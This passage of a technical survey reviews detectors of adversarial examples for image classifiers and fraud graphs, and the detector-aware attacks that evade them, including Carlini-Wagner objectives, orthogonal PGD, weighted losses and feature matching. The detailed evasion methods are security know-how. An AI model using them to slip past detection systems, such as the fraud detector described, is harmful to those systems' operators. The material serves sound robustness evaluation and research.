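*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains why the detector-aware attack failed. The attack uses the gradient of the distances to the image's current nearest neighbours, but those neighbours change as the attack alters the image. The attack therefore gets stuck, even though adversarial examples that evade the detector exist.

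The attack made no use of LID. It targeted the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and was optimised for high confidence and a small L-infinity size. With perturbations of at most ε = 0.015, about 4/255, it cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The LID detector passed 97% of the resulting images as benign, compared with 98% of clean images. Roughly 95% of attempts (0.98 × 0.97) therefore fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. The perturbations were only half the usual 8/255 limit, so reaching high confidence didn't require an unusually large budget.

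Athalye and colleagues tested detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner examples and on FGSM. Neither had seen confident attacks, so retraining might have repaired them.

*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) tested that possibility. Lu, Chen and Yu used the networks and settings of Ma and colleagues and ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. First they trained a separate detector for each value of κ and tested it at the same κ. Then they trained one detector on examples from all five values together, so it had five times as many adversarial examples to train on. The table shows the results for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

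| κ | Detected, trained at this κ | AUROC | Detected, trained on all five κ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.99 | 45% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.94 | 43% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 43% | 0.83 | 43% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 43% | 0.83 | 44% | 0.82 |
| 40 | 40% | 0.83 | 42% | 0.82 |

Training a detector at the same strength as the attack wasn't enough. The detector trained at κ = 40 caught fewer than half as many attacks as the one trained at κ = 0.

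Lu and colleagues report no false positive rates, but we can estimate them roughly. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.83 and a detection rate of 40% would imply a false positive rate of about 6%. Raising the detection rate to 89% at κ = 40 would mean flagging about 45% of clean images. So these detectors did better than chance, but not well enough for most uses.

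Lu and colleagues conclude that training on the mixture ruins performance. On CIFAR-10 this is true at low confidence (κ = 0 and 10), where the specialised detectors had worked, but from κ = 20 upwards the mixed detector did about as well as the specialised ones. On MNIST, the specialised detectors caught between 31% and 59% of Carlini-Wagner examples. Mixed training lowered that rate at four of the five values of κ and left it unchanged at κ = 30.

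Detection also varied with the rule the attack used to choose which example to keep. On CIFAR-10, with the attack's confidence κ set to 0, a detector trained on EAD caught 43% of EAD examples when the attack kept the example with the smallest combined L1 and L2 size, and 65% when it kept the one with the smallest L1 size. In both cases, the detector had trained on examples made in the same way.

### Attacks made on another network

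An attacker without access to the target classifier can attack a different network and hope that the examples also fool the target. Higher confidence makes this more likely to work. Lu and colleagues tested it with detectors trained on the same attack and κ, but using the target network. Their figures give the share of attempts that the detector caught and the share that got past it but were still classified correctly. Subtracting both from 100% leaves the undetected success rate (for EAD, with the combined-size rule):

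| κ | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 19.0% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 28.5% | 48.4% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| 30 | 50.8% | 65.8% | 6.6% | 13.8% |
| 40 | 61.4% | 68.0% | 9.6% | 19.4% |

On MNIST, the rise comes almost entirely from the attack fooling the target more often. The detector caught between 26% and 39% of Carlini-Wagner examples throughout. An attacker in this position has to use high confidence anyway, and the detector provides little protection at those settings.

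### Why can a larger perturbation be harder to detect?

The trend in these experiments seems to contradict a mathematical analysis by Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, which links larger perturbations to higher LID. They consider an original image a, its altered version b and a clean reference image c. Let s be the distance from a to b (the perturbation size) and y the distance from b to c. Write F(r) for the share of images that lie within distance r of b. Apart from a small correction term, their upper and lower bounds on the LID of b both equal

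ln( F(y)/F(s) ) / ln( y/s )

This is the same growth formula, comparing the number of images within two distances of b. As the perturbation grows, s tends to get closer to y, which shrinks the denominator. If ten times as many images lie within y as within s, the formula gives 3.3 when y is twice s and 12.6 when y is only 1.2 times s. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average LID estimate rose as the perturbation grew.

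The result doesn't apply directly to the detector of Ma and colleagues. Weerasinghe and colleagues measured distances in the raw image data rather than in the network's layers. Their perturbations were also very large, up to 2.5 times the distance from the original to another image in the dataset. They report that the bounds become numerically unstable for perturbations near zero, and most inconspicuous attacks are probably that small.

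The same paper shows that the bounds also depend on the perturbation's direction, and are lower when it moves the image towards the clean reference image. In the experiments, only 5.56% of perturbations on MNIST and 0.65% on CIFAR-10 did this. Movement towards clean data may well be more common inside the network. An attack that makes the classifier very confident in "cat" has to give the final layers values much like those of a clean cat photograph, which moves the image towards clean data in those layers.

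An idealised calculation for the softmax layer, where Ma and colleagues found the clearest difference, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the classifier assigns almost 100% probability to one class for every clean image. A random sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, and the detector uses the 20 nearest of these.

- An attack at κ = 0 leaves two classes tied at 50%. The output is then about 0.71 from those of all 20 images in the two classes. The ratios are all close to 1, so the LID estimate is very large.
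- A clean cat photograph has about ten cats very close to it, say at 0.01, while the next ten images are about 1.41 away. The average logarithm is −2.5, so the estimate is only 0.4.
- An attack at κ = 10 gives the wrong class at least 99.9% probability. Its output sits among those of the clean cats, and its LID estimate is about as low as theirs.

In this idealised case, the softmax signal has disappeared by κ = 10, regardless of how the pixels have changed. The detector trained at κ = 10 still caught 65% of attacks, so other layers must contain some evidence of the attack.

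A confident attack can still be easy to detect. BIM-b also goes far past the decision boundary, yet the LID detector trained on it had an AUROC of 0.998. This may be because BIM-b keeps changing the image for all 50 steps, while Carlini-Wagner, once it reaches the confidence margin κ, only shrinks the perturbation. LID may therefore depend more on how an attack changes the activations across layers than on the attack's size or confidence alone.

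### Why doesn't training on a mixture help?

A logistic regression assigns one weight to each LID value. If strong and weak attacks change a value in opposite directions, no single weight suits both.

Suppose clean images have an average score of 0, weak attacks +2 and strong attacks −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. In a training set with equal numbers of both attacks, the adversarial average is 0, the same as for clean images, so the regression can't separate the two using this score. A detector that flags extreme scores on either side would work better. At a false positive rate of 5%, split evenly between its two thresholds, it would catch about 52% of each kind of attack, compared with 64% for a one-sided threshold that targets only that kind.

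The uncertainty score reversed in this way in Ma and colleagues' experiments. LID may also reverse in some layers, but the signals can't have cancelled completely, because Lu and colleagues' mixed detector still had an AUROC of 0.84 at κ = 0.

### Looking at the middle layers

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector designed specifically for mixed confidence levels. The detector first measures how much each input value contributes to the prediction, using a method called leave-one-out. It sets one value to zero at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls, which takes 3,072 altered copies for a CIFAR-10 image. Near the decision boundary, the contributions are more spread out for an adversarial image than for a clean one. The detector measures this spread by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

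High confidence hides this signal, as it does for feature squeezing, because the probability barely changes. With two classes, if masking a pixel lowers the top class's logit by 0.5, that class's probability falls from 52% to 40% when its lead was 0.1 logits, but by only about a billionth when its lead was 20.

The multi-layer version, ML-LOO, therefore measures how the same masking affects individual neurons in the middle layers, whose outputs don't saturate in the same way. It computes the interquartile range for each neuron and combines the results with a logistic regression. Yang and colleagues reason that a confident attack with a small perturbation must shift the features gradually across the layers, so the middle layers should still show signs of uncertainty.

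Each detector was trained on 1,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 examples, with κ drawn at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, and on their clean originals. This range was meant to make the classifier about as confident on the adversarial images as on clean ones. A second experiment used PGD with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The table shows the share of attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate. KD+BU combines Bayesian uncertainty with kernel density, an estimate of how common an image's features are among clean images. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the features lie from the average of each class, allowing for their normal spread.

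| Test attack | KD+BU | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 9% | 6% | 10% | 21% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed | 17% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 59% | 43% | 90% | 94% |
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 12% | 7% | 4% | 23% |
| PGD, mixed | 37% | 36% | 45% | 77% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 61% | 67% | 89% | 98% |

ML-LOO was the best detector in every row, but it missed 79% of Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0. The paper's claim that it detects adversarial examples "of various confidence levels" therefore overstates its performance at low confidence. In the paper's standard test, which used ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples (presumably at κ = 0) for both training and testing, ML-LOO and LID each caught 98% at the same false positive rate. Mixed training seems to have removed most of ML-LOO's ability to catch minimum-size attacks, as it did for LID in Lu and colleagues'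 work.

The two papers nearly agree on how well LID detects strong attacks, even though high confidence was the easiest case for all four detectors tested by Yang and colleagues. They report an AUROC of 0.82 for LID at κ = 50, and Lu and colleagues report 0.82 at κ = 40. The results differ at κ = 0, where Yang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, and Lu and colleagues report 0.84. One likely reason is that Lu and colleagues included κ = 0 in their training mixture, while Yang and colleagues started at κ = 1. The two papers also used different classifiers.

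The detectors were trained on attacks up to κ = 29 but also detected stronger ones, up to κ = 50. Similarly, the detectors that Metzen and colleagues trained on small perturbations also detected larger ones. If a designer has to leave part of the range out of training, these results suggest leaving out the strongest attacks.

When trained on Carlini-Wagner examples, ML-LOO generalised to several other attacks that stop near the decision boundary, but not to attacks that use a fixed budget. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 96% of examples from DeepFool, 97% from the Boundary Attack (another method that minimises L2 size) and 91% from JSMA. It caught only 48% of PGD examples and 14% of FGSM examples. When trained on PGD or FGSM examples instead, it caught 98% and 99% of them respectively.

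### Combining several detectors

Combining detectors works well when they fail at different perturbation strengths. For example, we can flag an image when either the trace or the noise detector of the toy model flags it, and assume that their errors are independent.

| Perturbation size | Trace detector | Noise detector | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 99% | 99.6% |
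| 0.75 | 91% | 49% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 99% | 2% | 99% |

The combination catches at least 95% of attacks at every size from 0.5 up, with only slightly more false alarms than the trace detector alone.

Adding a detector with the same blind spot helps much less. Suppose two independent trace detectors each catch 11% of attacks of size 0.1, which can succeed against a classifier with a margin below 0.1. Together they catch 20% and flag almost 10% of clean images. Loosening one detector's threshold until it flags as many clean images would catch 18%, so the second detector adds about two percentage points. The gain is even smaller if the detectors tend to miss the same images.

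Published results look more like this second case. Ma and colleagues tested kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty, separately and together, against five attacks on each of three datasets. In these 15 comparisons, the combination beat the better of the two by at most 4.3 AUROC points out of 100, and in four it was slightly worse. Athalye and colleagues cite *Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, a 2017 paper by He and colleagues, to support the point that an ensemble is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

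Ma and colleagues retrained the combination of kernel density and uncertainty for each attack, so its results don't directly test coverage. A combination can be valuable without beating the best detector on any one attack, if it comes close to the best on all of them. But it can still leave a gap, as the two-part detector of Yun and colleagues did at the smallest budgets.

### A test with two sides

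Yu and colleagues' detector combines a noise test and a step count, which place opposite demands on an attacker. Random noise rarely changes the classifier's answer on a natural image, but a gradient-based attack can change it in a few steps, because a wrong answer is always nearby in some direction. Yu and colleagues expected most adversarial images to lack at least one of these properties. An image just across the decision boundary should fail the noise test, and one pushed deep into the wrong class should need too many steps to leave it.

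In the toy classifier, an attacker facing only the noise test could use any size from about 1.0 upwards. Adding the step test narrows the choice to sizes near 1.0. An attack of size 1.5 passes the noise test but ends 1.0 beyond the boundary, twice as far from it as the clean image. Moving it back takes about twice as many steps, so it fails the step test. An attack of size 1.0 ends exactly as far from the boundary as the clean image and passes both tests.

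Real networks have many classes and curved boundaries, so an attacker may find it harder to pass both tests at once. Yu and colleagues report a fundamental trade-off between the two for attackers who know the detector. On ImageNet, with the false positive rate set so that 20% of clean images were wrongly flagged, their detector caught 49% of such attacks in the worst case, while earlier detectors caught none. This is better than flagging 20% of images at random, but it still misses about half the attacks.

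Tramèr and colleagues circumvented this detector too in 2020, getting past both tests while staying within the perturbation limits for which its designers had claimed robustness.

### Planning for the worst strength

A designer who combines detectors also has to decide how much weight each should get. Average performance is a poor guide, because an attacker will choose the strength at which the combination does worst. A minimax rule chooses the weights to make that worst case as good as possible. If detector j catches a share TPRⱼ(s) of attacks at strength s, and the designer uses it for a randomly chosen fraction wⱼ of images, the rule is

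choose w to maximise the minimum over s of [ w₁·TPR₁(s) + w₂·TPR₂(s) + … ]

where the weights add up to 1. For the trace and noise detectors in the toy model, and attacks of size 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0, the best weights are about 73% and 27%. The worst-case detection rate is then 73%, compared with 64% for the trace detector alone and 2% for the noise detector alone. The false positive rate is about 4%.

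Flagging an image when either detector raises an alarm did better in this example because it uses both scores for every image. It caught at least 95% of adversarial images, with a false positive rate of 7%. A designer can also apply the minimax rule to such combinations by choosing the two thresholds for the worst strength, instead of choosing which detector to run.

The worst case covers only the strengths the designer considered. Weighting the detectors also cannot raise the detection rate at any strength above that of the best single detector at that strength. For example, at size 0.1 the toy detectors catch 11% and 10% of attacks, so every weighting catches between 10% and 11%.

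## What changes when the attack is aimed at the detector itself?

A designer who plans for the worst attack strength still assumes that the attacker ignores the detector. A detector-aware attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. As the perturbation budget ε rises, a trace-based detector usually catches oblivious attacks more easily, but a detector-aware attacker can use the larger budget to hide the trace.

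### The joint objective

Write J for the classifier's loss and D for the detector's score. The usual approach adds the two together with a weight, σ, and looks for the perturbation within the budget that maximises

(1 − σ) · J(x + δ) − σ · D(x + δ)

At σ = 0, this is an ordinary fixed-budget attack. At σ = 1, the classifier has no effect on the attack, and leaving the image unchanged is usually enough to evade the detector.

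The toy model from earlier shows why a larger budget helps. The clean image is 0.5 from the decision boundary, and the trace score rises by 4 for each unit the image moves towards the boundary. Suppose that moving in a certain direction parallel to the boundary lowers the score by 3 per unit. An oblivious attack doesn't move in that direction, because doing so doesn't affect the classifier. A detector-aware attack moves just far enough to cross the boundary and uses the rest of its L2 budget, √(ε² − 0.5²), to move in the direction that lowers the score.

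| Budget ε | Oblivious attack flagged | Detector-aware attack flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 77% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 91% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 99% | 1% |

At ε = 0.5, no perturbation budget is left for evading the detector, so the detector-aware attack is the same as the attack that ignores the detector. At ε = 1.0, the detector flags the detector-aware attack less often than it flags clean images (5%).

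For any classifier and any detector, the best achievable undetected success rate can never fall as the perturbation budget ε rises, because every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. A real attack can still do worse with a larger budget, but that drop comes from its search for perturbations and should not be credited to the detector.

### Why a badly chosen weight makes a detector look strong

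If the toy budget stays at 1.0 and J rises by 1 for each unit moved towards the boundary, the best direction for the weighted sum goes 1 − 5σ units towards the boundary for every 3σ units sideways.

| Weight σ | Distance moved towards the boundary | Fools the classifier? | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Yes | 99% |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.14 | 0.58 | Yes | 4% |
| 0.15 | 0.49 | No | – |
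| 0.20 | 0 | No | – |

The detector catches 4% of successful attacks at σ = 0.14, but a researcher who tried only σ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would conclude that it catches at least 60%.

The best weight σ also depends on the budget. At ε = 0.6, an attack with σ = 0.14 doesn't reach the boundary, and σ has to be lowered to about 0.10. A researcher who tunes σ at one budget and keeps it for the whole sweep may therefore get a meaningless curve.

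Real networks have curved losses, which makes choosing the weight harder still. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out that the weight has to suit both the start and the end of the search, and that in the worst case no single value does. The typical failure, which they call "perturbation waste", is that the attack keeps using its budget on a condition it has already met. It pushes the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer, or it fools the classifier by a wide margin while the detector still flags the input. An evaluation that counts these failed attacks as successes for the detector will overestimate how well it works.

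### The first weighted attack, and a detector trained to resist it

Metzen and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2017, in the same paper as their detector. It extends the basic iterative method. At each step, every colour value moves by

α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇J) + σ · sign(∇J_det) ]

where J_det is the detector's loss when the correct answer is "adversarial", so that raising it lowers the detector's output. Where the two signs agree, the value moves by the full step α. Where they disagree, it moves by only 1 − 2σ of a step in the classifier's direction, which is a fifth of a step at σ = 0.4. The perturbation therefore builds up fastest in the pixels that help with both aims.

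Metzen and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and eleven values of σ, the weight given to fooling the detector, from 0 to 1. They excluded altered images that the classifier still got right, because when σ is near 1 the attack can pass the detector by leaving the image unchanged. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the detector's accuracy was close to chance and the classifier's fell below 30%.

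They then trained a new detector against this attack. During training, they altered each image with probability one half, using the detector's current gradients and a weight drawn at random between 0 and 1. The training converged without much tuning, although in principle the attack and the detector could have kept changing in response to each other without settling. The new detector's accuracy stayed above 70% at every weight.

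That is a real improvement, but 70% accuracy is not much protection. If clean and adversarial images are equally common and the false positive rate is 5%, the detector catches only 45% of attacks. This result is for an L-infinity budget of 1/255, the smallest in the study. Oblivious attacks should leave the faintest traces at that budget, but detector-aware attacks are probably easiest to detect there, because they have so little room to fool both the classifier and the detector. Metzen and colleagues give no detector-aware results at 2/255 or more.

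They suggest two reasons why the retrained detector is harder to fool. Fewer images may fool both networks, or such images may still exist but be harder for gradient descent to find. Only the first would make the detector safe against a better search. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, 25 rounds of retraining didn't stop a fresh attack on the final detector, although that detector read logits and the budget was 8/255.

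### How much extra perturbation did ten detectors cost the attacker?

In their 2017 survey, Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled both the classifier and the detector, rather than fixing a budget and counting detections. They compared its average L2 size with that of the smallest perturbation needed to fool the classifier alone. A good detector should force the attacker to make a much larger change.

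One attack on detectors that are themselves neural networks treats "adversarial" as an extra class. To succeed, the attack must make the chosen wrong class score higher than every other class, including "adversarial". When the detector flags the input, "adversarial" is the highest-scoring rival, so the attack focuses on evading the detector. Otherwise, it focuses on fooling the classifier. This largely avoids having to balance two losses.

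Six of the ten detectors have directly comparable figures:

| Detector | Images | L2 size without it | L2 size with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that takes the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Branch network that takes hidden features | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density of hidden features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
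| Uncertainty when units are switched off at random | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Blurring the image before classification | MNIST | 2.05 | No increase |

Metzen and colleagues designed the branch network, which was trained here on ordinary attacks and not with their later method. Carlini and Wagner's oblivious attack exposed a weakness in it even before they aimed an attack at the detector. The detector caught about 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM, but only 81% of the Carlini-Wagner examples, while wrongly flagging 28% of clean images.

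The remaining four did no better:

- One detector relied on principal component analysis, which re-expresses an image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the data. On MNIST, adversarial images contained far more of the rarest patterns than clean ones did. The reason turned out to be the blank border around the digits, which attacks usually disturb. An attacker can avoid the trace by leaving the border alone, whatever the size of the perturbation, and on CIFAR-10 there was no trace to begin with.
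- Another kept only the commonest patterns before classifying the image. With 25 of them, an attack on a simple network needed nearly three times the perturbation, but an ordinary convolutional network with no defence at all was harder to fool than that.
- A detector that analysed the hidden layers in the same way failed against the oblivious attack. On MNIST, its first stage caught 62% of the examples and wrongly flagged 37% of clean images.
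- The last compared a whole set of images with a clean set. It couldn't tell 100 adversarial MNIST images from clean ones, or 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

Blurring is the clearest example of how an attacker who knows the detector can evade it without a larger perturbation. An attacker who didn't know about the blur had to triple the size of the perturbation to keep the image misclassified after blurring. But averaging each 3 × 3 block is the same as adding one more layer to the network, so an attacker who knows about the blur can include that layer when computing the perturbation. With this method, the average size didn't increase.

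The dropout detector, which uses the Bayesian uncertainty score described earlier, held up best and gives the clearest example of a misleading test. When Carlini and Wagner first tried their combined objective, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to the uncertainty score, which is computed from probabilities rather than logits. Its scale changes so much during the search that no single constant balances it against the size of the perturbation. They switched to the simpler aim of making many fixed versions of the network, each with different units switched off, all give the wrong answer. This succeeded 98% of the time.

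On CIFAR-10, evading the dropout detector took perturbations with an average L2 size of 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner give as a fivefold increase. They call the result "entirely imperceptible". That may be too generous, because a change of 1.1 spread evenly over the image is about 5/255 per colour value, and most people in the trials described earlier noticed 4/255 on larger photographs. Carlini and Wagner accept that on MNIST the attacks on the dropout and kernel density detectors were starting to become visible.

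A detector that can be evaded can still make an attack harder. Two of the ten detectors forced the attacker to change the image noticeably more on MNIST, and dropout also did so on CIFAR-10. The kernel density detector was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the time the adversarial image looked more typical than the original.

Limited-knowledge attackers, who have to work on a copy of the detector, can compensate by making higher-confidence adversarial examples. Low-confidence examples made on one copy of the branch detector got past another copy 84% of the time. Higher confidence raised this to 98% but increased distortion by 28%. For the dropout detector, higher confidence raised the transfer rate from 90% to 98%, with 15% more distortion. The confidence parameter κ therefore still matters in detector-aware attacks, mainly because raising it helps examples succeed despite differences between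 the copy and the real detector.

### Attacks without a fixed weight

Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight that balances fooling the classifier against fooling the detector. Their selective attack checks the classifier at every step and tries to fool only the detector if the image is already misclassified as intended, or only the classifier if it isn't.

This can go back and forth, because a step that lowers the detector's score may also undo the misclassification. The orthogonal version removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other aim. If u is the step that would help with one aim and v is the gradient for the other, the attack takes

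u − ( u·v / ‖v‖² ) · v

which is at right angles to v. In the toy model, the fastest way to lower the trace score is to move 4 units back from the boundary for every 3 sideways. Taking away the backward part leaves the sideways movement, which is exactly what the best attack uses.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested four published detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence plants weak spots in the classifier during training, so that attacks tend to fall into them and produce a recognisable pattern of activity.
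- Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's hidden activity.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier's prediction with that of a companion network, which first applies a wavelet transform to the image. Its designers thought it especially good at detecting small perturbations.
- The steganalysis detector, borrowed from the search for hidden messages, checks how the differences between neighbouring pixels follow each other.

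The next table gives the undetected success rate under L-infinity limits of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) and 0.031 (about 8/255). Every attack aimed for a randomly chosen target class, which is harder than causing any misclassification. Each row shows the better of the two attacks, except for steganalysis, where only the orthogonal attack was run.

| Detector | Highest in the original tests | ε = 0.01, 5% FPR | ε = 0.031, 5% FPR | ε = 0.01, 50% FPR | ε = 0.031, 50% FPR |
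|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 92% |
| Dense-layer analysis | 13% | 83% | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | 9% | 93% | 100% | 77% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 54% | 62% |

With a false positive rate of 5%, all four detectors failed completely at the larger budget. The last two columns show the effect of ε more clearly because the attack still has room to improve, although no one would deploy a detector that flags half of all clean images. Success rose with the budget for three of the detectors but fell from 93% to 92% for the honeypot. A perfect search could not do worse with a larger budget, so that drop comes from the attack's imperfect search.

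The choice of attack mattered most at the small perturbation budget. Against dense-layer analysis at ε = 0.01, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack only 37%. At ε = 0.031, both reached 100%. A researcher who had tried only the orthogonal attack at the small budget would have concluded that the detector stopped nearly two-thirds of attempts. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method to new detectors without thinking about how each one works.

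The designers of two of the detectors, the honeypot and dense-layer analysis, confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded detection. The steganalysis result is weaker evidence because Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote that detector, replacing its ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network, which is easier to attack with gradients. The result shows that an attacker can disguise the pixel statistics, but the published detector might have been somewhat harder to beat.

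### A 2026 detector with no classifier to fool

In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy (2026) look for fraudulent accounts in networks, such as phishing wallets on Ethereum (the XBlock dataset) and banned users on Reddit. "Adversarial" here means a fraudulent account, not an altered photograph. Their detector measures how well an account's features, such as its transaction statistics, agree with the average features of its neighbours. Legitimate accounts tend to resemble the accounts they deal with, but newly injected accounts don't. The detector's AUROC was at least 0.97 on both datasets against four kinds of fraud that didn't use its gradients.

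They also ran a PGD attack with full access to the detector, starting from real fraudulent accounts and taking 50 steps at each of six L-infinity budgets (ε). The attack has no separate classifier to fool and so no loss weight to set, which isolates the effect of ε. On XBlock, the AUROC fell from 0.90 at ε = 0.01 to 0.66 at ε = 0.5. On Reddit, it was 0.42 at ε = 0.1 and 0.07 at ε = 0.5. At 0.07, the detector rates a random fraudulent account as more legitimate than a random legitimate one 93% of the time.

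The attack is unrealistic in that it changes the neighbours' average directly. Real attackers control their own features and connections but not the existing accounts around them, so they may not be able to produce the combinations that PGD found. However, a longer or better search could only have lowered the AUROC, so the 0.66 on XBlock does not show that the detector would withstand a determined attacker.

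In a simpler experiment in the same paper, which needed no gradients, Bayram and Cordy gradually replaced the neighbourhood average of fraudulent accounts on XBlock with that of typical legitimate ones. At a threshold set for 5% false positives, the detector caught 66% of the fraudulent accounts at the start, 56% at the halfway point and 4% once the replacement was complete.

### Was the attack on the driving detector strong enough?

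Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) claim in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that their detector works even when the attacker targets it. The detector runs two networks on the same street scene, one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines. It then checks how many objects match in location and label, and gives a consistency score from 0 to 1. A low score suggests an attack. The method of Klingner and colleagues, described earlier, is similar but compares edges instead of objects.

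Clean images scored 0.91 on average. A PGD attack on only one of the networks brought this down to 0.1 or less, because the boxes and outlines no longer agreed. An attack on both networks at once scored 0.34, since each network went wrong in its own way. The detector-aware version also rewards agreement between the two:

β · (agreement) + (1 − β) · (loss of the first network + loss of the second)

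It scored 0.52. The AUROC fell as β rose, to 0.95 at β = 0.995. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detector is effective against this attack.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 still misses about a quarter of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, assuming that the scores of clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with equal spread. There are several reasons to think that a better attack would evade the detector more often.

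The detector-aware attack seems to have used much of its budget on unnecessary damage. It cut mean average precision, the usual measure of accuracy in this field, from 29.8 to 1.2 for one network and from 19.8 to 2.7 for the other, on a scale of 0 to 100. Few attackers need to remove every object from the scene. An attacker who removed only a single pedestrian from both outputs would leave most of the boxes and outlines in agreement, and the score would barely change.

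The agreement term also only approximates what the detector measures. It compares the networks' early proposals, before they discard duplicate boxes, while the detector compares the final boxes and labels. An attack can make the proposals more alike without improving the final match by nearly as much. The AUROC was still falling at the highest weight Chen and colleagues report, where it reached 0.95, so a higher weight might have lowered it further. They acknowledge that the loss function could be better.

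The paper recommends pairing networks with similar designs because those pairs caught ordinary attacks best, with an AUROC of 99.9%. But the detector-aware attack appears to have been tested on a pair with different designs, since its accuracy figures match those for RetinaNet with a transformer backbone and Mask R-CNN with a ResNet backbone. Attacks transfer more easily between similar networks, so an attacker might find it easier to make both networks in a recommended pair go wrong in the same way.

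Chen and colleagues varied the budget from 1/255 to 16/255, but only for the ordinary attack on a single network. The AUROC rose with ε, as expected when a larger perturbation makes the two outputs disagree more. This result doesn't show how the detector would perform against a detector-aware attack as ε grows, and the toy model suggests that the AUROC could well fall.

### When the detector judges a batch

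The figures so far count single images or accounts. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a whole batch of incoming images could have come from the same source as a reference set of clean images. To set the threshold, it shuffles the two sets together many times and records how large a difference arises by chance. A 5% false positive rate here means that it wrongly flags one clean *batch* in twenty.

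Detection rates for batches and for single images aren't comparable, because pooling images can raise the detection rate even when the evidence in each image stays the same. Suppose a weak detector flags 11% of adversarial images and 5% of clean ones, like the toy trace detector at r = 0.1. If an alarm goes off whenever the detector flags at least ten images in a batch of 100, it will go off for 67% of batches made up entirely of adversarial images and 2.8% of clean batches.

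The attacker can respond by mixing adversarial images with clean ones. If only 20 of the 100 images in a batch are adversarial, the detector flags the batch 9% of the time. Batch detection therefore adds another setting to vary, the share of adversarial images. Even when the detector flags a batch, it doesn't identify which images are adversarial.

USAD distinguishes adversarial images from clean ones by how widely the classifier's internal features spread across the batch and how those features respond to Gaussian noise. Zhou and colleagues tested it against L-infinity and L2 attacks, varying the budget from 1/255 to 8/255, the batch size from 10 to 80 images, and the share of adversarial images in a batch down to 20%. With only ten images and a budget of 4/255, USAD detected essentially every adversarial batch.

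They also state that it remains robust against "a well-designed adaptive attack". Earlier claims of this kind have often failed because the attack used to test them was poorly suited to the detector, as Carlini and Wagner's own first attempt on dropout was. One demanding test would use the feature matching of Tramèr and colleagues. If an attacker matched every image in the batch to a different genuine image, the batch's features would have nearly the same spread as clean ones. The main obstacle would then be the response to noise, which the attacker could target by averaging the attack over noisy copies, as in the mimicry attack. A larger ε would make both kinds of matching easier, so the most informative test of Zhou and colleagues' claim would measure the share of these attacked batches that the detector catches at several budgets, with the batch size and the share of adversarial images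 held fixed.

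## Is there a limit to what a detector can cover, and what does a guarantee cost?

Testing alone can't show that a detector withstands every perturbation within a budget, because a better attack may succeed where others failed. A theorem that ties detection to classification gives an idea of how much protection is plausible, and some detectors have a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size.

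One limit is the distance between real images of different classes. Suppose a real photograph of a dog lies at distance D from a real photograph of a cat. No detector can protect both against changes of size up to D, because it would have to accept the dog photograph as clean and also reject it as an altered photograph of the cat.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proves a more useful limit in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. The paper treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either names a class or rejects the input. The system is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr shows how to turn any such system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust on the same images at distance ε/2.

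Given an input x′, the new classifier does the following:

1. It runs the system on x′. If the system names a class, that is the answer.
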